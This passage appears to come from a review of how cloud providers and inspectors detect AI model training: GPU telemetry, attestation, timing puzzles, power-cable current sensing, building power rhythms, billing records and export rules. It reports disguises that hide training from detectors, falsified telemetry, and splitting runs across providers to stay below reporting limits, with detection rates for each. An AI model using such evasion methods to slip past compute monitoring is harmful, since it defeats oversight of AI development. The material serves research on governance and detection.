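All the tests ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Training spread over many machines uses different network connections, so its readings may look different, although Rahman and Tajdari expect it to remain distinctive. The tests also used only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. The same method might work with chips from AMD, Google or Huawei, but it would need new data for each.

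The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs. None used custom low-level code, which would let a skilled evader control individual kernels. Most tenants lack the expertise to write such code, but AI agents can already rewrite whole projects, so lack of expertise may not remain much of an obstacle.

The study also covered a limited range of permitted jobs. Rahman and Tajdari name inference services with many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics as gaps. All three are common on commercial platforms, so the false-positive rate could be higher there than in the study. The readings also cover a whole GPU, so if several tenants share one, the provider gets a mixture of their activity and may not be able to tell whose job is training.

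A more basic assumption is that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable on a hosted notebook or a university cluster, where the provider controls the operating system and the tenant can't easily alter the monitoring software's output. On a rented virtual machine, the usual GPU readings are often available only from inside the machine, and a tenant with full control of it could send the provider false readings.

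To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for a source of readings that the person using the machine can't alter, a digital signature to protect the readings on their way to the provider, and a way to verify the monitoring software itself. These protections need hardware support, and the researchers leave open whether engineers can build them. When the evader controls the machine, all of their results for disguised training depend on whether they can.

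Hardware readings are least trustworthy where the provider can't read the tenant's scripts, which limits their value on shared platforms. They are still useful on a cluster because they apply equally to private programs that no list contains and to thorough rewrites of known ones. But when a tenant rents a whole machine, the provider may have to rely instead on electrical measurements taken from outside it.

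### Training for what?

Hardware readings, like the code, can't show whether a model was trained on photographs of the licensed actor or the unsuspecting colleague. If both models are trained with the same script on the same number of equally large photographs, the GPU performs practically the same operations for each, so even a better detector couldn't tell them apart.

Dedicated face-swapping programs may be a partial exception, because some of them train a network of their own design. From one minute of readings, Tang and colleagues could identify which of 26 network types a job was training, so a provider might be able to recognise a popular face-swapping program this way. This remains untested. The training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari name involve image classifiers and language models, and their detector only identifies whether a job is training. Even if recognising the program worked,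 the provider would learn only which program was running, not whether the people depicted had consented.

The MIT results also weaken the claim that this kind of monitoring preserves privacy. Rahman and Tajdari are right that the readings contain no weights or training data. But if a provider can work out the type of network from the readings, it can learn something about a tenant's unpublished work, and the tenant might reasonably object.

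Telemetry is best suited to a ban by activity, but it can also narrow the search under a ban by purpose. The earlier platform runs 10,000 jobs a week, of which 3,000 are training. If the study's error rates applied to whole jobs, the detector would flag about 2,970 training jobs and 210 others each week. The provider could then apply more intrusive checks only to the flagged jobs and leave the other 6,800 or so alone. The detector would miss about 33 training jobs, and these are unlikely to be a random selection, because the tenants the provider is looking for have the most reason to disguise their training.

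## Measuring from outside the machine

A tenant who controls a whole machine can falsify its hardware readings, for example by replaying old ones from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a better detector doesn't help, because it never receives readings from the real job.

Confidential computing creates a similar problem for providers by encrypting the tenant's memory. The problem is harder for an inspector when the organisation that runs the computers is itself suspected, for example, of breaking a promise not to train models above a certain size, because that organisation controls the building as well as the software.

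### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing keeps a tenant's memory encrypted while the machine is using it. The hardware holds the keys, and the provider's software never gets them, including the layer beneath the tenant's virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The server also encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

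The provider of such a machine can't list the tenant's processes, read the script, scan the photographs or test the finished weights. Blocklists, fuzzy hashes, code review and image classifiers therefore don't work unless the tenant cooperates. NVIDIA turns off detailed profiling in this mode because a profiler could leak what the encryption protects, so the provider probably couldn't use detailed counters for spot checks either.

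The protection slows the tenant's work only a little. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, found that it slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3% and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, so fine-tuning an image model on a single GPU might slow down less.

Energy use stayed the same or fell slightly, so electrical measurements from outside the machine should still contain useful information. However, a detector depends on how the current varies from moment to moment, which Asad and Grunseid did not examine.

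### What attestation can prove

A provider that can't read a tenant's software can ask for attestation, a signed proof of which software the machine started with. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The hardware supplies cryptographic hashes of the initial software and settings, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in confidential mode (*EnclaveX*, 2026).

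A provider can learn nothing about an unfamiliar program from the hashes, so it can recognise only software it has approved in advance. This suits a narrow service such as Microsoft's confidential inference service, which publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A provider that bans all training could similarly require tenants to run an approved inference program.

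Attestation is much less useful on a general platform. If the approved software includes a Python interpreter, a tenant can pass attestation and then load any script. Shiina and colleagues also note that a protected machine doesn't by itself restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. Someone still has to check how the approved program behaves.

The approved program could itself check for violations of a ban based on the purpose of training. A fine-tuning program might compare the tenant's photographs with a list of known abuse images before training, and report to the provider only whether it found a match. Attestation would assure the provider that the tenant was running the program with the check, and assure the tenant that the provider couldn't see the other photographs.

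Shiina and colleagues built something comparable for AI agents. Their system, CORDE, lets a user's data leave the protected machine only after it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. This added 0.44% to the time agents took on a standard set of tasks. The researchers did not test fine-tuning. Like a check outside the machine, a check inside it would miss new abuse images and couldn't establish whether an adult had consented.

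Attestation also depends on the hardware's keys staying secret. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites successful attacks on hardware protections made by Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, some of which were cheap. NVIDIA does not claim that its protections withstand advanced physical attacks. A cloud tenant can't normally open the server, so physical attacks matter much more to an inspector checking a company that owns its machines.

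A chip could in principle count its own operations in a way its owner can't alter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such meters as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Testing a GPU with puzzles

Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that would work even if both the server and the GPU were untrustworthy. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. A GPU busy with other work takes longer, so a late answer suggests undisclosed activity.

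In one kind of puzzle, the GPU tries different inputs until a formula gives a number below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, while the tester can check the answer with a single calculation. Solving times vary widely by chance, so the tester needs many answers before drawing a conclusion. Other puzzles require a long chain of steps that the GPU can't do in parallel, or multiplication of large matrices, which makes up most of the computation in AI models.

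The researchers also tested a memory check. The tester fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that depends on it. If the tenant has moved the data out to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it from the server's ordinary memory. With 60 GB of data on an H100 GPU, this delayed the answer by more than a third of a second.

These measurements come from real T4 and H100 GPUs, but the competing work was language model inference. A late answer shows that the GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not whether training is the cause. Monfared and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to later work and give no false-positive rates.

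The puzzles also interfere with legitimate work. Running them continuously used extra power and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test barely slowed the models, but it occupies most of the memory a customer is paying for. It may also leave enough memory free for a deepfake job. An 80 GB GPU holding 60 GB of test data has 20 GB free, not far below the 24 GB mentioned in the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues collected.

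### Measuring the electric current

A probe around a GPU's power cable measures the current, and the tenant's software can't falsify the readings. The current is a physical side channel, meaning a measurable effect of computation outside the software. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection wrongly flags other workloads as training.

Gargiulo and Kulp have since tested the idea on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They measured changes in the current with a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a cable, and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training, including LoRA. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

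Their detector works in two stages, like Rahman and Tajdari's. On models held out of its training data, it sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. About 55% of the traces came from training, so labeling every trace as training would have been about 55% accurate.

The weight update is the clearest sign of training, since inference has no such step. The GPU is busy with arithmetic during the forward and backward passes. During the update, it probably spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so the current briefly drops and fluctuates more slowly.

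Much cheaper equipment might be good enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, accuracy was still 94.6%. But that left about 38,000 readings a second, so the result doesn't show that a server's ordinary power meter would work.

The researchers also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference. The table shows how much of this training the detector recognised. Detection is given as a range where it varied between the 17 models, and lost speed is relative to ordinary full fine-tuning on four of them.

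| Kind of disguise | Detector trained on no disguises | Detector trained on the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detector recognised at least 99% of cases for three disguises it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88% of cases where LoRA training was mixed with inference. LoRA changes few weights, so its update is short and has little effect on five-second averages. This combination was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which recognised only 43% of cases when the evader knew how the detector worked.

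Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that searches the trace for the brief drop in current itself. This raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule for this disguise, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

This weakness matters more for deepfakes than for the largest AI models, because most of the celebrity models on Civitai were LoRAs, whose makers can tolerate slower training. If a disguise cut the speed by 69%, a 15-minute job would take about 49 minutes. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only language models, so it is also unclear how well their detector would recognise even an undisguised image LoRA.

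### Learning only the permitted work

A detector trained on examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise that isn't among those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried one-class detection. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the detector learns only from recordings of that work and flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson used an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that separate individual recordings from the rest through repeated splits. Each split divides the recordings at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, such as how regularly the current fluctuates. An unusual recording tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the score threshold so that only a small share of a second set of permitted recordings exceeded it. To avoid reacting to one odd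 reading, the monitor raises an alarm only when most of several consecutive five-second windows exceed the threshold.

The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU and one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

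The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the 28 minutes the GPU spent generating text, which is too short a time to show that false alarms would be rare. Kimpson's upper estimate is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. The study also did not test LoRA training mixed with inference, or disguises adapted to the detector.

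The method depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out something the operator has declared, the monitor will usually sound the alarm whenever that work runs. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period. That makes the monitor useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the detector may learn to treat training as normal, or the threshold may end up too high for training to exceed. The monitor then raises no alarm, whether or not the operator is hiding anything. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold but not in those the detector learned from, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised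 no false alarms.

An inspector can guard against this by supervising the recording and occasionally running known training to check that the monitor flags it. This test isn't conclusive, because one corrupted detector still flagged ordinary training while missing disguised training. The recordings also need to cover several days, because detectors that learned from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same activity on other days.

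Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on the new recordings. The detector trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every window in which the language model was reading prompts. The detector trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain some of these errors. Even so, a provider shouldn't expect 97% accuracy from a downloaded detector that it hasn't tested on its own machines.

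An alarm from one-class detection means only that the GPU ran something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. On a platform where tenants may run almost anything, nearly every new program would set it off.

### The rhythm of a building's power use

Fitting a probe to every GPU requires a lot of equipment and access to every server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect a large training run. When many GPUs train one model together, they compute and then exchange their results, which takes less power. The building's power use therefore rises and falls with each training step, about once a second. Ordinary inference serves many unrelated requests, so it has no such shared rhythm.

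The training rhythm drifts when a GPU overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers instead divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. They then look for the path through the frames with the highest score,

V = (1/N) [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|].

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency among the 23 in frame j, and L is the strength of the fluctuation at that frequency on a logarithmic scale. The second sum subtracts one point for each position the path moves between frames.

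Suppose three frames have fluctuations of strength 2 at positions 10, 11 and 11. That path scores (6 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.7. Random noise might produce fluctuations of strength 1.5 at positions 4, 15 and 9, but a path through them would score (4.5 − 17)/3 ≈ −4.2. The method therefore favours a strong rhythm that changes slowly.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power readings. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted within the range tested. The detection rate of one test that looks for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a meter that records only half-hourly totals would be useless.

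Varying the amount of work between weight updates was the only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested that hid much of the training from this method. Its strongest form hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods. But a large training run lasts for days or months, so the inspector can combine the evidence from many periods.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would wrongly flag about three of them on a day without training. For each period, the researchers therefore calculate p, the chance that a building without the large training run would score at least as high. They convert each p to a factor, 1/(2√p), and multiply the factors over time. Without training, each factor averages 1, so the product seldom becomes large. Raising the alarm when the product reaches 1,000 limits the chance of ever raising a false one to about 0.1%, provided that the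 periods are independent. Starting from 1, two consecutive periods with p = 0.0002 would trigger the alarm, since 35.4 × 35.4 ≈ 1,250. With this rule, the researchers detected, within a day, 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise.

The model learns less from disguised computation, though the computation runs just as fast. The researchers measured this penalty by training a model with 30 million parameters on one A100 GPU. Depending on the version of the disguise, the evader needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The strongest disguise required 93% more, which fell to 81% when the researchers tuned the training settings. The version that required 267% more was always detected within six hours. At 93%, disguising a $100 million training run would add $93 million, but nobody knows whether the penalty is the same for large models.

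The simulation is more reliable for training than for inference, because the training part uses published measurements of power use, while the researchers devised the inference part themselves and did not check it against real readings. Other regular loads, such as large batches of inference and the GPUs' own power control, could also cause false alarms. Energy storage between the computers and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and the inspector would then need to measure closer to the computers or at the storage.

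The method is also unsuitable for finding someone training a deepfake model. All the simulated buildings contained several small training and fine-tuning jobs, which the detector had to ignore. On the single A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts, because one GPU doesn't have to wait for others.

### What an ordinary cloud provider could use

The building study is the only one of these that relies on simulated readings, but the experiments on real hardware were small.

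| Method | Evidence | What a positive result shows | Use for a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Real hardware and existing services | The machine started with approved software | Good for services with a few approved programs |
| Puzzles | Real hardware, two GPU models, no error rates | The GPU is busy or its memory is full | Poor, because they take resources from paying tenants |
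| Current sensing with examples of training | Real hardware, one GPU | The GPU is probably training | Possible on whole-machine rentals, with a probe for each GPU |
| One-class current sensing | Real hardware, one GPU | The GPU is running undeclared work | Possible for a short, fixed list of jobs |
| Building power | Simulated readings, with some costs measured on one GPU | A large, regular load is running | Possible for very large training runs only |

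Gargiulo and Kulp name physical access as a major obstacle to current sensing. That obstacle is serious for an outside inspector, but a cloud provider that owns its servers already has access. However, most tenants who rent whole machines are allowed to train models on them, so evidence of training is seldom enough reason for the provider to act.

More simply, outside measurements could be used to check the readings from inside the machine. Many providers can already measure a server's total power draw. If the tenant's software reports idle GPUs while the server is drawing several hundred watts more than it does at rest, something is wrong with the report. This check would catch only crude falsification, but it needs no probe or trained detector.

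## Account, payment and usage records

A provider needs to know who is paying for a machine, how many GPUs it has and how long the tenant has used it in order to send a bill. It therefore has these records even when it can't see inside the machine, such as when the memory is encrypted. It can use them to estimate how much computation a tenant could have done, and sometimes to tell whether several accounts belong to one person.

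### What the records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cloud companies could help governments oversee the largest AI models without reading customers' code. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. The table groups the records the paper describes.

| Record | Examples | What the provider can learn | Can the tenant falsify it? |
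|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, address, card or bank account, sometimes an identity document | Who the tenant claims to be and who pays | Often, unless the provider checks |
| Access | IP addresses, device identifiers, times of use | Whether accounts may share an owner | Often |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the tenant could have done | Hardly ever |
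| Network and power | Traffic between machines and to the internet, electricity used | Whether machines are working on one job | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| GPU activity | How busy the processor and memory are | Whether the job resembles training | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |

Billing records are hard to falsify because a tenant who wants 512 GPUs has to request them. Identity records are much easier to fake. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use AI to make convincing pictures of fake identity documents.

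Providers can link accounts by comparing these records. Two accounts that use the same card and device probably have the same owner. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, since students in a classroom may all share one. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose making providers responsible for detecting when one customer uses several accounts. They think providers probably already do this to enforce their own terms.

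### How much computation a tenant could have done

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating the amount of computation from such records. Let n be the number of chips, t the rental time in seconds, P the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Then

computation = n × t × P × u.

An H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. The table applies the formula to a large customer and a small one.

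| | 512 H100s for 30 days | One H100 for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × seconds | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 3,600 |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 5.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations at 100% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fraction of 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation | about 1/190 | about 1/70,000,000 |

The 40% row is a realistic estimate, not an upper bound, because a tenant's program might be unusually efficient. To get an upper bound, the provider has to set u to 1 and use the chip's highest peak, which is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Even then, the 512 GPUs could have performed only about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, under 3% of the 10²⁶ that triggered the former American reporting duty. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than 15 years to reach 10²⁶.

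The provider can therefore be certain that this customer did not exceed the limit on the provider's machines. A larger total would not prove that a customer did exceed it, since the customer may have trained many small models or only run inference. But very few customers rent enough chips to reach the limit. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the rounded peak performance used here, the figure is about 38,000.

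A compute limit that also depends on the type of training data is harder to enforce. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that the same executive order had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At 40% utilisation, the 512 GPUs would pass that threshold in under six days, but the bill would not show whether the data was mainly biological.

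Billing records are almost useless for detecting deepfake training. The earlier ten-minute fine-tuning job needed 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a single H100 could finish 24 such jobs in an hour. Suppose 6,000 of a platform's 10,000 weekly jobs use one GPU for an hour or less, including all 30 that train deepfake models. If the provider flagged all 6,000, its precision would be 0.5%, half of what it would get by flagging every training job.

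### How Heim and colleagues would classify large jobs

The amount of computation a customer used does not show what it was for. Heim and colleagues propose a way to find out whether a very large customer is training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time. The provider first lists the hardware configurations that could train such a model at reasonable cost. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few kinds of machine. The provider then records or simulates known jobs on each configuration and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings.

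When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then compares the answer with the classifier's result and investigates further if the result is inconclusive. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to keep tens of thousands of chips constantly busy, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the internet.

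If a provider asks customers to declare what they are training, it can check their declarations against their usage. If a customer says it is training several small models, but all its machines exchange data as though they were training one, the provider has good reason to ask for an explanation. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a trade group's response to a proposed US rule, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their models. Relying on certifications would cost providers less, but a customer determined to evade the rule would also be willing to sign a false one.

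Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the provider reports its suspicions to a regulator. The best classifier they cite had about that error rate on research data. Suppose 200 customers have hardware on the list and ten of them are training frontier models. A classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag nine or ten of those ten, along with about as many innocent customers. The provider could feasibly investigate 20 flagged customers, but not 2,000.

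They also concede that jobs are harder to classify when customers disguise them, and expect more customers to try this as frontier models become more profitable. Their main reply is that disguising a job may cost too much. As with hardware readings, that cost matters far less for small jobs.

The process was not meant to establish a model's purpose in the way a deepfake ban requires. Heim and colleagues write that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on without direct access to the customer's code or data.

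### Signals on free notebooks

Providers of free notebooks look at different records, because their most common problem is people who use more than their share. On Colab, Google gives priority to people who are actively programming, disconnects idle notebooks, and limits free ones to 12 hours. A notebook that keeps a GPU busy for most of that time while nobody edits or runs anything is probably doing a long unattended job. The job could be training a face-swapping model, but it could just as easily be a student's course project left running overnight.

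Another signal is a tenant using the notebook only to start a separate web interface, then working from that interface. Google says it often ends free sessions in which people do this to generate content. It says these uses need a lot of computing power and are not what the free tier is for. The provider can detect such an interface from the web server running on the virtual machine, or from traffic that bypasses the notebook, without looking at the generated content.

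Whether such a signal is good evidence depends on the rule. A tenant who runs a web interface on the free tier has broken a rule meant to save resources, regardless of what images they make. Under a rule meant to prevent harm, such as a ban on deepfakes, running the same interface is very weak evidence of a violation, since most people who use one are presumably making harmless images.

Paying also frees tenants from the free-tier restrictions, and Google lets subscribers to its most expensive plan run code continuously for up to 24 hours if they have enough credit. Someone training a deepfake model can therefore pay for permission to do long runs and use a web interface. The deepfake ban still applies, but the provider needs evidence of the deepfake itself. A provider that has mostly caught deepfakes through its free-tier rules would lose those cases when the users pay.

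Google's ban on using several accounts to get around restrictions mainly protects the free allowance, since a person with five accounts could otherwise use five times as much. But it also covers restrictions on access, so Google can use it to remove someone who opens a new account after being suspended for making deepfakes. A person can still keep separate accounts for work and private projects, as long as they don't use them to get around a limit.

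### Mining on GitHub Actions

The best-known case of someone spreading work over many free accounts is a cryptocurrency mining operation that the security company Sysdig described in October 2022. The operation used GitHub Actions, which lets programmers run automated tests on GitHub's machines with some free use for each account, and two similar services, Heroku and Buddy. Sysdig counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, about 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. In January 2023, Palo Alto Networks linked the same group to more than 130,000 accounts on various cloud platforms. At its busiest, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

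Structuring means splitting one large job over several accounts or providers so that each part looks small. The term comes from banking, where criminals divide a large payment into smaller ones to avoid an automatic report. A limit on each account did not stop the cryptocurrency miners, because they could always open another. Their registrations were much more revealing than the use of any one account, because opening 200 accounts an hour requires automation.

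A provider can apply the same idea to AI training by adding up usage across linked accounts. This would help against someone who spreads a long training run over many free accounts, but not against someone who needs one GPU for 15 minutes and so has no reason to open a second account.

### Splitting one training run between providers

Adding up usage is much harder when the accounts are with different companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider a developer who wants to train a frontier model while staying below the size at which the law requires a report. The developer might train in stages, with each provider continuing from the previous provider's weights. The developer might also train copies of the model at several providers at the same time and exchange updates between them, or disguise the training as other work.

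Under their proposal, each provider flags jobs that are large or fast enough to be part of a frontier training run, or that use unusually fast connections between machines. It reports them to other providers or a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's name. Whoever receives the reports then adds up the computation C₁, C₂ and so on for each customer. If the jobs together took time T, the customer needs a closer look when

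ΣCᵢ ≥ the limit on computation, or ΣCᵢ / T ≥ the limit on speed.

Suppose the law requires a report at 100 units of computation, and a customer runs four successive 30-unit jobs, each with a different provider. Each provider sees a job well below the limit, but the total is 120 units. If the customer used four false identities, the shared records would show four unrelated customers with 30 units each. The method therefore depends on reliable identification as well as shared records.

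The limit on speed is useful because dividing a training run into stages reduces the number of operations in each stage but not the speed at which they are performed. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, before the model becomes outdated. To perform 10²⁶ operations in that time, the developer needs the equivalent of about 5,300 H100s running at 40% utilisation throughout, regardless of the number of stages.

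The providers would also compare how much data simultaneous jobs exchange, since copies of a model normally share updates after every step. Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if the copies can train almost independently. They discuss experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of 500, but these used small models on four servers. They argue that a frontier model's remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to notice.

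That argument has since weakened. The models in those experiments had at most a billion parameters, whereas Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such techniques make it much more feasible to split a training run between providers, and that detecting a split run will be difficult unless providers share information. It describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain.

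Seferis and Fist support their claims with reasoning, not experiments. Nobody has run the method on real customer records, so its error rates are unknown. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss less training, because they argue that few companies can afford to train a frontier model and that inspecting those companies would not be too costly.

Under Seferis and Fist's proposal, a large enough job counts as possible training even if it looks like inference, so tenants cannot remove it from the total just by disguising it. This partly answers Rahman and Tajdari's objection that each provider must first recognise training on its own machines, so the defence fails if tenants can disguise training as other work. However, the proposal would also flag every large inference service, and an inspector would need a reliable classifier or access to the customer's work to clear it.

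Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen limit would itself discourage developers from splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of frontier models has usually needed about ten times as much computation as the last. If the limit is slightly above what current models use, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers, and there may not be that many with enough chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring use below the limit, where the separate parts of a split run would appear.

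Ansari attributes to Mueller the more fundamental criticism that AI computation is just distributed computing, so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. This seems too strong for today's largest models, which still need thousands of specialised chips. It fits small fine-tuning jobs much better, because people can run them on a graphics card at home.

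### Legal duties to identify customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would also have let the department restrict certain foreign customers' access, and it would have required providers to report foreigners training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Each provider would have needed a written programme, similar to those at banks, for collecting, checking and storing customers' details.

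The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The duty to report AI training rested on Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded. The identification duty came from a January 2021 order that the rescission did not affect, so the department could still revive that part.

The US government has since concentrated on customer checks abroad, through its controls on chip exports. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in the Federal Register, changing how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips. One condition is that the final recipient must screen its own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

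A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or a listed group of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or owned by a parent company based there. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that they must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

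The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, so the customer with 512 would fall below it. Unlike the 10²⁶ threshold, it limits capacity, so a data centre can apply it before the customer has run anything. The rule also counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, which makes one form of structuring less useful. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

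The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the export-control office used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. The office had also supported a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient.

None of these export rules requires an American provider to identify an American who rents one GPU. They focus on who owns large foreign customers, and a provider could comply fully without learning anything about the faces in a tenant's photographs.

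### Privacy and competition

The 2024 proposal met strong objections over privacy. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the digital-rights organisation CDT pointed out that providers would have to ask Americans for documents too, because they couldn't otherwise tell who was foreign. For foreign customers, providers would have to keep payment details and a record of every visit for long periods, which might conflict with European data-protection law. CDT also argued that the reporting duty would force providers to give the government information that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbids them to hand over without a subpoena or similar legal process.

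Heim and colleagues answer some of this by proposing a narrower scheme that would apply only to customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, and would mostly use records that providers already keep. Providers could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect nearly all customers, but the rest would still have to trust governments not to misuse the records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this trust is limited, noting that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

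If providers share reports with each other, a competitor could learn who is training a large model and when. Replacing names with identifiers helps only a little, because so few companies can train such a model. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting to a central body, which would at least keep the details from direct competitors. Heim and colleagues also want a technical system that lets providers compare records without revealing them, but warn that even this could raise questions under competition law.

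Compliance costs could also favour the largest cloud companies, which can spread them over more customers. Strict rules in one country might drive customers to providers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because their scheme covers only providers with very large clusters and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They suggest making verification tools freely available to smaller providers and agreeing on international standards, like those governments have adopted against money laundering.

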